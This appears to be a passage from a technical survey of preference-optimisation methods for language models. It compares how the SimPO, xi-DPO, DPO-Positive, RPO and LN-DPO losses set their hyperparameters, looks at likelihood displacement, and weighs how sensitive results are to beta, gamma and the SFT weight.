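| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct v0.2 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.3 |

Gamma in the v0.2 run is about twice the earlier value for the same model, but the target lead is about half as large. The win rate rose from 44.7% to 53.7%, though most of that increase probably came from the better labels, since DPO improved by eight points with the same data change.

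SimPO's developers have since advised users to try a beta near 10, as researchers at Meta suggested, and to tune gamma as a fraction of beta, from about 0.25 to 0.4. They consider gamma less critical than the learning rate. Li and Xu (2026) also tune this ratio in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, where the loss keeps SimPO's beta and gamma but defines the reward differently.

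The table can't show whether the data explains the spread in its values, because the learning rates differed as well. A small margin might suit low-gap pairs, and that fits Mistral-Instruct, whose pairs came from its own samples. But Meng and colleagues built the first Llama-3-Instruct dataset in the same way, and its best gamma was 1.4. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, object to using one gamma even within a dataset. Their method computes a margin for each pair during training, as does the one in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025).

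### The case against beta and gamma in xi-DPO

Fan, Wu and colleagues (May 2026) try to explain in *ξ-DPO* why beta and gamma are so hard to set, then replace both with a single number, xi.

They argue that beta also filters out pairs the policy already separates well, through the same sigmoid factor as in DPO. With gamma at zero, SimPO gives three example pairs the following weights.

| Gap in average log-probability | Weight at beta 5 | Weight at beta 10 |
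|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (wrong order) | 4.62 | 9.93 |
| 0 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 (well separated) | 0.38 | 0.07 |

Changing beta changes the weights of both the badly ranked pair and the well-separated one. A higher beta lowers a pair's weight only where beta × gap is above about 1.3, so it still raises the weight of pairs with small positive gaps. Fan and colleagues think this explains why, in the beta-DPO experiments, low-gap data did best with a small beta and high-gap data with a larger one.

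To study gamma, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with SimPO on low-gap and high-gap data and had GPT-4 judge the results. The target leads in the table are calculated from their settings.

| Gamma | Target lead, low-gap data (beta 2) | Win rate | Target lead, high-gap data (beta 10) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.2% | 0.6 | 31.5% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 46.9% | 0.3 | 30.7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 49.5% | 0.1 | 30.2% |

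Fan and colleagues conclude that gamma matters far more on low-gap data. This is hard to accept because the low-gap and high-gap runs used different values of beta. At gamma 6, the low-gap run had a target lead of 3, meaning chosen tokens had to be about 20 times as probable as rejected ones. The high-gap runs never had a target above 0.6. The one low-gap run with a comparable target, 0.5, was the best of the three. High-gap data might have collapsed too at a target of 3, but the experiment didn't test this. It does show that an unreachable margin can badly damage a model, and that comparing values of gamma at different values of beta is misleading.

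They also offer a theoretical reason why low-gap data should need a smaller gamma. A length-normalised DPO loss has the same form as SimPO's, with the reference model's scaled gap in place of gamma, so they treat the two as equivalent. But the reference gap differs for every pair and is often negative. In all four datasets they measured, the median gap under the starting model was zero, so it can't be used to choose a positive constant for gamma.

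### From two settings to one

The new loss makes three changes to SimPO. The first replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error, (beta × gap − gamma)², much as in IPO. The squared error is lowest when beta × gap equals gamma, whereas SimPO's loss keeps falling beyond that point, although Fan and colleagues describe the two objectives as equivalent.

The second change divides the gap by the size of the two averages added together:

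ratio gap = (average log-probability of chosen − average log-probability of rejected) / |sum of the two averages|

Multiplying both rewards by beta would scale the numerator and denominator equally, so beta cancels. Log-probabilities are never positive, which keeps the ratio between −1 and 1. For the worked pair it is 0.2/2.0 = 0.1. Under the reference model both answers average −1 per token, so the pair's ratio started at zero. Training treats the denominator as a constant, so only the difference in the numerator produces updates. The denominator still affects the size of those updates, and pairs with highly probable answers get larger ones because their denominator is small.

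The squared error would also pull back pairs whose ratio gap has gone beyond the target. The third change prevents most of this with a LeakyReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant:

xi-DPO loss = [LeakyReLU(xi − ratio gap)]²

When xi is 0.35, the loss for the pair in the worked example is 0.25² = 0.0625. Once the pair's ratio gap passes 0.35, it has almost no influence on training.

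To choose xi, the user runs the starting model over the dataset, computes every pair's ratio gap, and takes the 95th percentile of those gaps for low-gap data or the 99.9th for high-gap data. This takes one pass over the data and no trial training runs. Fan and colleagues set the percentile higher for high-gap data because they expect its labels to be less reliable and want the clearly separated pairs to keep contributing. For low-gap data, they fear that a strong signal would cause overfitting.

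A given xi implies that the rejected answer's average log-probability should be (1 + xi)/(1 − xi) times as negative as the chosen answer's. The next table shows this factor alongside the length-controlled win rates that Fan and colleagues report.

| Model | Class of data | Xi | Factor | SimPO | AlphaDPO | xi-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | high-gap | 0.90 | 19 | 43.8% | 46.6% | 47.1% |
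| Mistral-Instruct | high-gap | 0.45 | 2.6 | 30.2% | 32.3% | 33.2% |
| Llama-3-Instruct v0.2 | low-gap | 0.35 | 2.1 | 55.6% | 58.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | low-gap | 0.28 | 1.8 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 75.4% |

The method beats SimPO on all four models, by two to three points. Li and Xu estimate the combined error from training and AlpacaEval 2 at about 2.5 points, and their attempt to reproduce the best SimPO model with identical settings scored 51.9% instead of 53.7%. A single lead of this size would be weak evidence, but four in the same direction make a small real gain plausible. The comparison with AlphaDPO is inconclusive, with three narrow wins and one loss. On Mistral-Instruct, SimPO's developers had reported 32.1%, which is higher than the baseline used here and would shrink the lead over SimPO to about one point.

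Fan and colleagues also trained a model to write database queries, a task where a program can check the answers. Accuracy rose from 51.0% before preference training to 69.0% with xi-DPO and 68.7% with SimPO, which used its original published settings with no new search. On this task, at least, the published values of beta and gamma did about as well as a margin computed from the data.

### How sensitive the results are to xi

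Fan and colleagues say that performance stays stable as long as xi lies in a reasonable range, but they tested narrow ranges. On Llama-3-Instruct v0.2, moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile raised xi from 0.25 to 0.35 and the win rate from 56.4% to 57.5%. On Mistral-Instruct, moving from the 97th to the 99.9th percentile raised the win rate from 32.4% to 33.2%. In both cases the top of the range scored best, so the sweeps do not show where performance starts to fall.

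Two runs outside these ranges give some idea.

| Model | Recommended percentile | Win rate | Other class's percentile | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct v0.2 | 95th | 57.5% | 99.9th | 19.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 99.9th | 33.2% | 95th | 29.3% |

Using the high-gap rule on the low-gap dataset lowered the score by 38 points. The resulting model wrote repetitive text and scored below the 24.0% it had before preference training. Using the low-gap rule on the high-gap dataset did much less harm, although it still left Mistral-Instruct slightly behind SimPO. Performance on the low-gap dataset collapses somewhere between the 95th and 99.9th percentiles, but there are no results between those two points to show where. Xi nearly doubles between the 95th and 99th percentiles alone, from 0.35 to 0.64.

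The LeakyReLU matters as much. Without it, the win rate on Llama-3-Instruct v0.2 fell from 57.5% to 21.7%. A plain ReLU, which completely ignores pairs beyond the target, scored 57.2%. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to the squared error, which they say pulls well-separated pairs back towards xi, and their training curves do show chosen rewards falling and rejected rewards rising. This may not fully explain the drop, because IPO has the same two-sided pull and still scored 40.6% on this model. Either way, the stable results near the recommended percentiles hold only for a loss that stops at the target.

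The user has to classify the dataset correctly as low-gap or high-gap before choosing a percentile. Fan and colleagues base this on the reward model that labelled the pairs. They call the data low-gap if the reward model is strong, because a strong one can rank answers of similar quality, and high-gap if it is weaker. Their own measurements don't support this classification very well. The 95th-percentile ratio gap is 0.23 for the "high-gap" Mistral data and 0.35 for the "low-gap" Llama-3 v0.2 data. These gaps measure the starting model's probabilities, not the quality of the answers, but the rule uses them to set xi.

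The results on the two Llama-3 datasets are even harder to explain. Both datasets are used to train the same model, and their gap distributions are nearly identical, with 99th percentiles of 0.60 and 0.64. Yet setting xi to the 99.9th percentile works well on one and ruins the model on the other. The distribution used to choose xi does not reveal the cause, which may be a difference in label reliability.

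The classification is also unclear for pairs that no reward model has labelled, such as human comparisons or Olmo 3's pairs of large-model and small-model answers. A cautious user could train one model at each percentile and compare the two on sampled answers, which would still take fewer runs than a grid search over beta and gamma.

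## The weight on supervised fine-tuning

Gamma and xi set the margin by which the policy should favour the chosen answer over the rejected one, but the policy can reach any margin while both answers become less likely. Many recipes therefore add an SFT loss on the chosen answer, weighted by lambda. *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (2025), for example, adds this loss to DPO to stabilise training.

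Researchers noticed the falling probabilities soon after DPO came into wide use. In 2024, Pal and colleagues proposed a modified loss, DPO-Positive, to counter the fall. Pang and colleagues added an SFT loss to DPO for the same reason, according to *Rethinking DPO* (2025). Early explanations blamed limited model capacity, interference between training examples or the preceding SFT stage. Razin, Malladi and colleagues showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) that the probabilities can fall without any of these, and named the effect likelihood displacement.

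Later work treats a fall in the likelihood of chosen answers as ordinary behaviour in DPO. *DPO-Shift* (2025) measured lower average log-probabilities for both chosen and rejected answers on a held-out test set, so the effect extends beyond the training pairs. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, DPO typically widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers by suppressing the rejected ones rather than by making the chosen ones more likely.

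### Why the chosen answer can become less likely

Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to a single prompt with one-token answers, where the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. After a short SFT stage on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on that prompt and recorded the largest drop in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten such prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
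|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Olmo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

The first row is harmless because the model's answer still means yes. In the other rows, some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

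A language model represents the prompt as a vector and scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that vector and the token's own. A DPO update moves the prompt's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. When "No" is chosen over "Never", the two tokens' vectors largely cancel because they are similar, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

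For longer answers, a short calculation shows when the fall occurs. Let C be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability with respect to the model's weights, and R the same for the rejected answer. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO gradient into a part that raises the chosen answer and a part that lowers the rejected one. Both parts carry the same weight, w = beta × sigmoid(−beta × Delta). A small step of plain SGD on one pair therefore changes the chosen answer's log-probability by

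learning rate × w × (C·C − C·R)

C·C is the direct upward push on the chosen answer's probability, and C·R is the side effect of pushing the rejected answer down. The chosen answer becomes less likely when C·R is larger than C·C, which can happen only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer has the larger gradient. Long answers and improbable answers tend to have large gradients, so the chosen answer is most at risk of becoming less likely when it is already likely and the rejected answer is similar but longer or less likely.

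Razin and colleagues derived a score of the same form, which they call CHES. It replaces the gradients with the vectors the model computes at each token:

CHES = (sum of chosen vectors)·(sum of rejected vectors) − (sum of chosen vectors)·(sum of chosen vectors)

Computing the score takes one pass over the data. In DPO runs on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, the probability of the chosen answers fell more in higher-scoring groups and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall, although earlier work had suggested it as a warning sign.

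DPO can make chosen answers more likely, as the low-scoring UltraFeedback groups show. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that DPO inevitably makes them less likely, because the average of log(policy(y) / ref(y)) equals minus a KL divergence. That holds for an average over everything the reference model might write, but chosen answers are a selected subset. The same work describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from most answers to the one that was already most likely.

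### When the fall does harm

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and refusals were preferred over compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so a reward model chose the preferred one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

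Adding an SFT term prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further, and keeping up to 15% gave similar results. The experiment is a hard case for DPO because so many of its pairs contain two answers of the same kind. Razin and colleagues think the displacement may often be benign in general instruction following, because such training has worked well.

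Hugging Face's trainer logs the average log-probability of the chosen answers, so users can easily check whether a run has the problem before adding a third setting to their search.

### The smallest weight that stops the fall

An SFT loss summed over tokens adds lambda × C·C to the earlier expression, so the chosen answer's log-probability changes by

learning rate × [w × (C·C − C·R) + lambda × C·C]

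The added term is never negative, as Razin and colleagues also prove. The fall stops when

lambda > w × (C·R / C·C − 1)

If a pair has a 100-token chosen answer and C·R is 1.5 times C·C throughout training, the smallest sufficient lambda is w/2 for a summed loss and 100 times that for a loss averaged over tokens.

| Beta | Delta | w | Lambda needed, summed loss | Lambda needed, averaged loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
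| 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.0142 | 0.0071 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 18 | 0.0046 | 0.0023 | 0.23 |

At the start of training, cutting beta tenfold also cuts the required lambda tenfold. At beta 0.1, the required lambda also drops by more than two thirds as Delta rises to 18. The actual lambda and the slope of the SFT loss with respect to the answer's log-probability both stay constant, so a weight that is just sufficient at the start becomes stronger relative to the preference term as the policy learns.

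*Rethinking DPO* concludes that a weight large enough to fully correct DPO makes the SFT loss dominate the update, and shows extreme loss patterns at a weight of 10. This need not happen for a single pair at a single moment, because at the threshold above, the SFT part of the update is never larger than the preference part. But the same lambda applies to every pair throughout training, so a value that protects the worst pairs early on may well dominate the rest of training.

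### The argument from over-optimisation

There is also a theoretical argument that the SFT loss limits over-optimisation, in which a policy exploits errors in its learned reward. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, illustrate this with three possible answers and one label, which marks a as better than b.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
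| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| A policy with the lowest possible DPO loss | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Best policy with an SFT term | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The DPO loss here depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of a and b. It is lowest whenever b has probability zero, even if the policy gives half its probability to c, the worst answer. The SFT term rewards a high probability for a, which rules that policy out.

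Their method, regularised preference optimisation (RPO), looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the labels reasonably well. It measures reward relative to a baseline answer, because labels reveal only differences, and subtracts the usual KL penalty. For any fixed reward function, the best policy is the one from the DPO derivation, and its penalised reward is beta × log Z. Subtracting the baseline answer's reward leaves

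beta × log Z − r(baseline) = −beta × log(policy(baseline) / ref(baseline))

The reference model's part is constant, so what remains is an SFT loss on the baseline answer. Liu and colleagues use the chosen answers as the baseline, which gives

RPO loss = DPO loss + eta × beta × SFT loss

The setting eta controls how pessimistic the reward function is, and lambda equals eta × beta.

With N preference pairs, RPO's expected reward provably falls short of a comparison policy's by an amount proportional to about 1/√N. The proof assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with a bounded reward and that the data cover the comparison policy's answers. It also assumes that the candidate reward functions form a suitably convex set and that training finds the exact optimum, both of which are doubtful for a language model.

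The guarantee is also loose, because it contains the factor (1 + exp(R))², where R is the range of the reward. With R = 5 and 60,000 preference pairs, the upper bound on the shortfall is above 50, even though no policy can fall short by more than 5.

The theory doesn't help much in choosing lambda either. The proof sets both eta and beta roughly proportional to 1/√N, so lambda should shrink in proportion to 1/N. In the main experiments, however, Liu and colleagues selected the same eta, 0.005, for datasets of about 60,000 and 7,000 prompts.

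In those experiments, the chosen answers kept a notably higher log-probability under RPO than under DPO. The effect on quality was small. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 23.3% for RPO and 21.2% for DPO on one model, and 15.5% and 15.4% on the other, which is within the benchmark's noise. The clearest gain came in a separate experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where RPO scored 49.9% and DPO 45.3%.

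### Why lambda is hard to carry over

At the start of training, DPO pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up with strength beta/2, while a summed SFT loss pushes it up with strength lambda. Halving beta after tuning lambda therefore doubles the relative strength of the SFT term. AdamW does not prevent this, because beta multiplies only the preference part of the gradient.

Writing lambda as eta × beta solves this part of the problem, because the ratio of the two pushes then starts at 2 × eta for any beta. This holds whether or not one accepts the theory behind RPO.

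The effect of lambda also depends on answer length if the SFT loss is averaged over tokens. The loss's gradient with respect to the answer's log-probability then has magnitude lambda divided by the number of tokens, so a given lambda acts ten times as strongly on a 100-token answer as on a 1,000-token one. The corresponding gradient in ordinary DPO does not depend directly on length.

### A sweep from 0.01 to 0.5

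Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, added an SFT loss to DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model that had been through SFT. They tried lambda values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.03 scored best on AlpacaEval 2. The table compares that setting with plain DPO and with their own method, HyPO, which sets the reference model's gap to zero on pairs where that model favours the rejected answer. Agreement measures how well the policy's likelihood ranking of the two answers matches the labels.

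| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO plus SFT, lambda 0.03 | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| HyPO | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

The gain from the SFT term is weak evidence that the term helps. The gain is smaller than the error of about 2.5 points that Li and Xu estimated for this benchmark, and the raw win rate did not change. The lambda value of 0.03 was also the best of five on the same benchmark that supplied the final score. Yuan and colleagues give scores only for the best value, so the sweep does not show how much a poor choice of lambda lowers the score.

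They stopped at 0.5 because the weighted SFT loss was then about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training, and they wanted the SFT term to remain secondary. The DPO loss starts at 0.693, so their SFT loss must have been about 1.4. Their formula sums the loss over the answer, but 1.4 is far too small for a sum over a typical answer and plausible for an average per token. The best value of 0.03 therefore almost certainly applies to an averaged loss.

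Matching the two losses catches large errors of scale, such as using a summed loss with a weight meant for an average. It does not match their influence on training, because beta changes the DPO push but not the starting loss. On a 300-token answer, lambda at its upper bound of 0.5 gives an SFT push of about 0.0017. The DPO push is 0.005 at beta 0.01 and 0.05 at beta 0.1, the two values in the DPO search. The SFT push is therefore about a third of the DPO push at the lower beta and 3% at the higher one.

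These percentages understate the SFT term's share of the weight update when the two answers have similar gradients. The preference update follows C − R, so most of it cancels, leaving the SFT update intact.

### Published weights on a common scale

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) developed CPO for machine translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They start from a constraint that keeps the policy close to the distribution of preferred translations. Such a constraint normally becomes a penalty whose weight depends on how tight the constraint is, but CPO adds the SFT loss with no coefficient, which is equivalent to giving it a weight, lambda, of 1. The default values in the training library Swift are 1.0 for lambda and 0.1 for beta.

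Mixed preference optimisation (MPO), a method for models that handle images as well as text, also gives the SFT loss a weight of 1. According to Hugging Face, it combines this loss with a DPO loss weighted at 0.8 and a second preference loss weighted at 0.2.

The next table converts the other recipes' weights into the SFT push as a share of the preference push. It assumes a 100-token chosen answer and a sigmoid factor of one half, as at the start of DPO. The beta values for RPO are inferred from Liu and colleagues' configuration tables, which list 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5 as "eta". That label contradicts their text and probably means beta.

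| Recipe | Beta | Published weight | SFT loss | SFT push as share of preference push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.1 | 1.0 | summed in the formula | 2,000% if summed, 20% if averaged |
| RPO, chat | 0.01 and 0.05 | eta 0.005 | summed | 1% |
| RPO, mathematics and coding | 0.5 | 0.2 | averaged | 0.8% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.01 or 0.1 | 0.03 | probably averaged | 6% or 0.6% |

The published weights differ by a factor of 200, but much of that is because they use different units. If CPO's code averages its SFT loss, all the shares lie between 0.6% and 20%. If it sums the loss, as in the formula, CPO is close to plain SFT.

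The RPO entry for chat is also uncertain, because a push of 1% seems too small to explain the clear difference in the chosen answers' log-probability. If the code applied 0.005 directly, without multiplying by beta, the shares would be 100% and 20%.

ORPO's lambda cannot go in this table because it weights the preference term, which Swift calls the odds ratio loss. Relative to that term, the SFT loss has a weight of 1/lambda, which is 10 when lambda is 0.1 and 2 when it is 0.5. Copying ORPO's 0.1 into a loss where lambda weights the SFT term cuts the relative SFT weight from 10 to 0.1.

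### Reducing the need to tune lambda

One option is to choose the share of the push and calculate lambda from it. For a share s and a typical chosen answer of n tokens,

lambda = s × beta / 2 for a summed SFT loss

lambda = s × beta × n / 2 for an averaged one

With s at 10%, beta at 0.1 and answers of 100 tokens, lambda is 0.005 for the summed loss and 0.5 for the averaged one. The share s still has to be chosen, and published recipes use different values, but it should carry over between values of beta and answer lengths better than lambda does. The share sets the balance only at the start of training.

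DPO-Positive keeps the balance under control later on. It adds a penalty inside the sigmoid, which acts only when the chosen answer is less likely than under the reference model:

DPO-Positive loss = −log sigmoid(beta × [Delta − lambda × max(0, log ref(chosen) − log policy(chosen))])

Lambda here is the strength of that penalty, not the weight of an SFT loss. In the worked pair, the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 10, so the penalty is zero and the loss at beta 0.1 is 0.153, as with DPO. In the variant where that log-probability fell from −100 to −105 while Delta was still 18, a lambda of 5 reduces the bracket from 18 to −7. The loss rises to 1.10, and the pair again produces a large gradient.

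While the penalty is active, the push on the chosen answer is 1 + lambda times the push on the rejected one. Both contain the same sigmoid factor, so this ratio holds at any beta and any stage of training. The chosen answer's log-probability can still fall despite the penalty. If it were 5 below its starting point and the rejected answer's were 60 below, the bracket would be 30 and the loss only 0.05.

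Other methods change the balance between the chosen and rejected answers for all pairs. Razin and colleagues prove that weighting the chosen answer's log-probability more heavily than the rejected answer's inside the loss helps in much the same way as an SFT term. *DPO-Shift* rebalances the influence of the rejected answer, and *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* also reduces the downward pressure on that answer's probability. SimPER, a loss without lambda, balances the gradients of the two answers.

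The same reasoning suggests a simple adaptive weight that multiplies each pair's SFT loss by the pair's current sigmoid factor, treated as a constant. The SFT push would then fade at the same rate as the preference push, so the ratio between them would stay where the user set it. But a pair the policy has already learned would lose most of its protection, even though updates on other pairs can still make its chosen answer less likely.

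## How much results vary with the settings

Rafailov and colleagues thought DPO needed hardly any tuning, while Meng and colleagues thought every preference method needed a lot. Experiments support both views, partly because researchers use "sensitive" for several different problems.

### What "sensitive" can mean

A method can be sensitive in that its best configuration scores far above a typical one. This matters most to people who can do only a few runs, because they will probably get a score close to the typical one.

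A method may also work well only within a narrow range of settings, so that a modest change ruins the model. xi-DPO has such a range on the Llama-3-Instruct v0.2 data, where setting the percentile for xi too high made the model collapse. A large gap between the best and typical results can occur even when this range is wide. If half the values in a grid are far too high, the typical run will be poor even if every value in the other half works well.

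The best value can also change between models or datasets. A range of good values that spans a factor of three is easy to hit if it stays the same, but if it shifts tenfold, anyone who copies a published value will miss it.

Random variation can look like any of these. Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds get different scores, because the seed affects the order of the training examples and the answers the model samples during evaluation. Suppose 24 configurations are equally good and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 24 will on average score 1.9 points above their true level, which looks like a gap between best and typical. Its settings will look like a peak, but repeating the experiment will probably put the peak somewhere else. With five configurations, the average excess is 1.2 points, so luck raises the best score more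 for a method with a larger grid.

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, measured one part of this noise. They trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, and scored the results by their overlap with the original text. When they sampled from a single trained model with 20 different seeds, its score ranged from 41.2 to 42.4, while the largest gain they found from adding DPO was 0.28. They averaged over seeds to detect such small differences, but the seeds varied only the sampling, and retraining the model would add more variation.

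### Length-normalised DPO

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, set out to find which method is most likely to give good results when the budget for tuning is limited. They compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, which they call LN-DPO. The last of these is the loss that Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 use with a beta of 5:

LN-DPO loss = −log sigmoid(beta × [change in chosen / tokens in chosen − change in rejected / tokens in rejected])

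Here "change" means the policy's log-probability for an answer minus the reference model's. In ordinary DPO, the variance of the change grows with the answer's length, and dividing by the number of tokens is meant to correct for that. For the worked pair, the bracketed term is 0.2, so the loss at a beta of 1.5 is 0.55.

The loss has the same form as SimPO's, with a margin that differs from pair to pair:

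LN-DPO margin = beta × [reference model's average log-probability of chosen − its average log-probability of rejected]

The reference model gives both answers in the worked pair an average log-probability of −1 per token, so its margin between them is zero and the loss is the same as SimPO's with gamma at 0. With gamma at 1.2 and the same beta, SimPO's loss would be 1.24.

LN-DPO requires a larger margin between the preferred and rejected answers when the reference model already ranks them as the label does, and a smaller one when it rates them about equally or ranks them the other way. Ahrabian and colleagues expect this to make the method less prone to overfitting and less sensitive to wrong labels. That seems reasonable when the reference model ranks answers fairly well, but they did not test it with deliberately mislabelled pairs.

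They generally prefer SimPO as a starting point, but suggest LN-DPO where a large departure from the starting model could damage its other abilities, because SimPO's loss has no reference model to limit that departure. They have little evidence for this advice. The best SimPO model's KL divergence was only about 7% higher than the best LN-DPO model's, and they leave tests of other abilities to future work.

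### Best and typical runs on Phi-3 Medium

Ahrabian and colleagues trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF and tested it on prompts from HH-RLHF. Both datasets concern helpfulness and safety, but their examples come from different sources, so the test simulates what happens when a released model receives requests unlike its training data. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the answers.

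The researchers first tuned the SFT stage so that every preference run began from a good model. They then trained with the settings below, combining each with one or three epochs and learning rates from 1e-6 to 2e-5. The study took roughly 86,000 GPU-hours.

| Method | Beta | Gamma | Combinations of beta and gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | none | 5 |
| LN-DPO | 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 | none | 6 |
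| SimPO | 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 24 |

At their best, the three methods were close. The next table gives DPO's results and the relative difference for the other two.

| Measure for the best configuration | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward score | 1.6 | +0.3% | +2.7% |
| Answer length in tokens | 119.8 | −15.9% | −22.9% |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 55.0 | −26.0% | −20.7% |
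| Wins against the dataset's chosen answers | 77.1% | +0.8% | +3.1% |
| Wins against the SFT model | 60.7% | +2.1% | +5.0% |

SimPO's small lead in score is weak evidence that it is better, because it had almost five times as many combinations of settings to pick from. The differences in answer length and divergence from the starting model are much larger. Both length-normalised methods reached about the same score with shorter answers and less divergence.

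DPO did worse away from its best configuration. When answers to the same prompts were compared directly, the best DPO model beat the best SimPO model 47.5% of the time. With each method at its 75th-percentile configuration, DPO won 44.3%. The researchers describe this as a sharp drop for DPO that SimPO and LN-DPO did not share. Because SimPO had also moved down to its 75th percentile, the 3.2-point difference shows only how much more DPO lost. Across the full grids, both SimPO and LN-DPO had higher average scores than DPO, and many DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model.

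The grids may account for some of this. DPO's beta values span a factor of 50, compared with 2.5 for SimPO and 3.5 for LN-DPO. The units also differ. If the training answers were about 120 tokens long, like those the best DPO model wrote, DPO's five values would correspond to 1.2, 6, 12, 36 and 60 on LN-DPO's scale, and only the lowest is within LN-DPO's range. A high beta stops training on each pair early, so the runs that learned nothing probably came from the upper end of DPO's grid, and nobody tried LN-DPO at comparable values. Ahrabian and colleagues say they extended each range until performance levelled off or became extremely variable. That would make the ranges comparable in one sense, but a 75th percentile still depends on how many poor values a grid contains.

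Some of DPO's fragility looks real. With lower betas, DPO scored higher, but its scores varied more across learning rates and epochs, and the researchers chose 0.05 as the best compromise. LN-DPO's best runs mostly used betas between 1 and 2, which is close to 0.01 on DPO's scale, and their scores varied less. So dividing by length seems to have made training steadier at roughly equal strength.

For SimPO, they recommend a beta of 1 or 1.5 and a gamma of about 1.2. These settings give a target lead of 0.8 to 1.2 in average log-probability, at least twice the 0.25 to 0.4 that SimPO's developers now suggest. SimPO's results varied little within this grid, but the best settings differed from those its developers found.

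### Two sweeps over beta with opposite results

Two experiments from 2026 show how widely sensitivity to settings can differ. In the arithmetic experiment by Hiss and colleagues, where the model had judged its own training pairs, changing beta changed the results greatly. The table gives the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt (pass@1) and at least once in eight attempts (pass@8).

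| Beta | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.06% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 6.50% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 8.75% | 38% |
| 2 | 12.81% | 52% |
| 5 | 13.56% | 53% |
| No preference training | 10.63% | 51.5% |

The default beta of 0.1 was the worst of the five values tested and cut the model's accuracy from 51.5% to 26%. The test had only 200 problems, but this fall is far outside the sampling error. The difference between beta 2 and beta 5 is well inside it. Accuracy therefore varied greatly between good and bad values, but there was no sign that the range of good values is narrow. The upper limit of that range is unknown because the best value, 5, was also the highest tested.

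Feng and Yang found that changing beta or the learning rate had almost no effect. They trained GPT-2 to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, with the correct label as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, accuracy on about 40,000 held-out examples was 89.72% with beta at 0.1, 89.75% at 0.2 and 89.69% at 0.5. With beta at 0.2, raising the learning rate to 2 × 10⁻⁵ lowered accuracy only to 89.61%. The sampling error on a test of that size is about 0.15 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

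There was little for the settings to change. The SFT model from which all these runs started already scored 89.87%, and the preference labels carried the same information as the labels used in SFT. The formula that they give for their loss also has no reference model:

loss = −log sigmoid(beta × [log-probability of correct label − log-probability of wrong label])

With only two possible labels, this loss is the ordinary classification loss when beta is 1. Other values of beta change how quickly an example's effect on training shrinks once the model gets it right, but the correct label is still the only target. In open-ended writing, though, probability can shift from both answers to other responses, as it did in the experiments on likelihood displacement.

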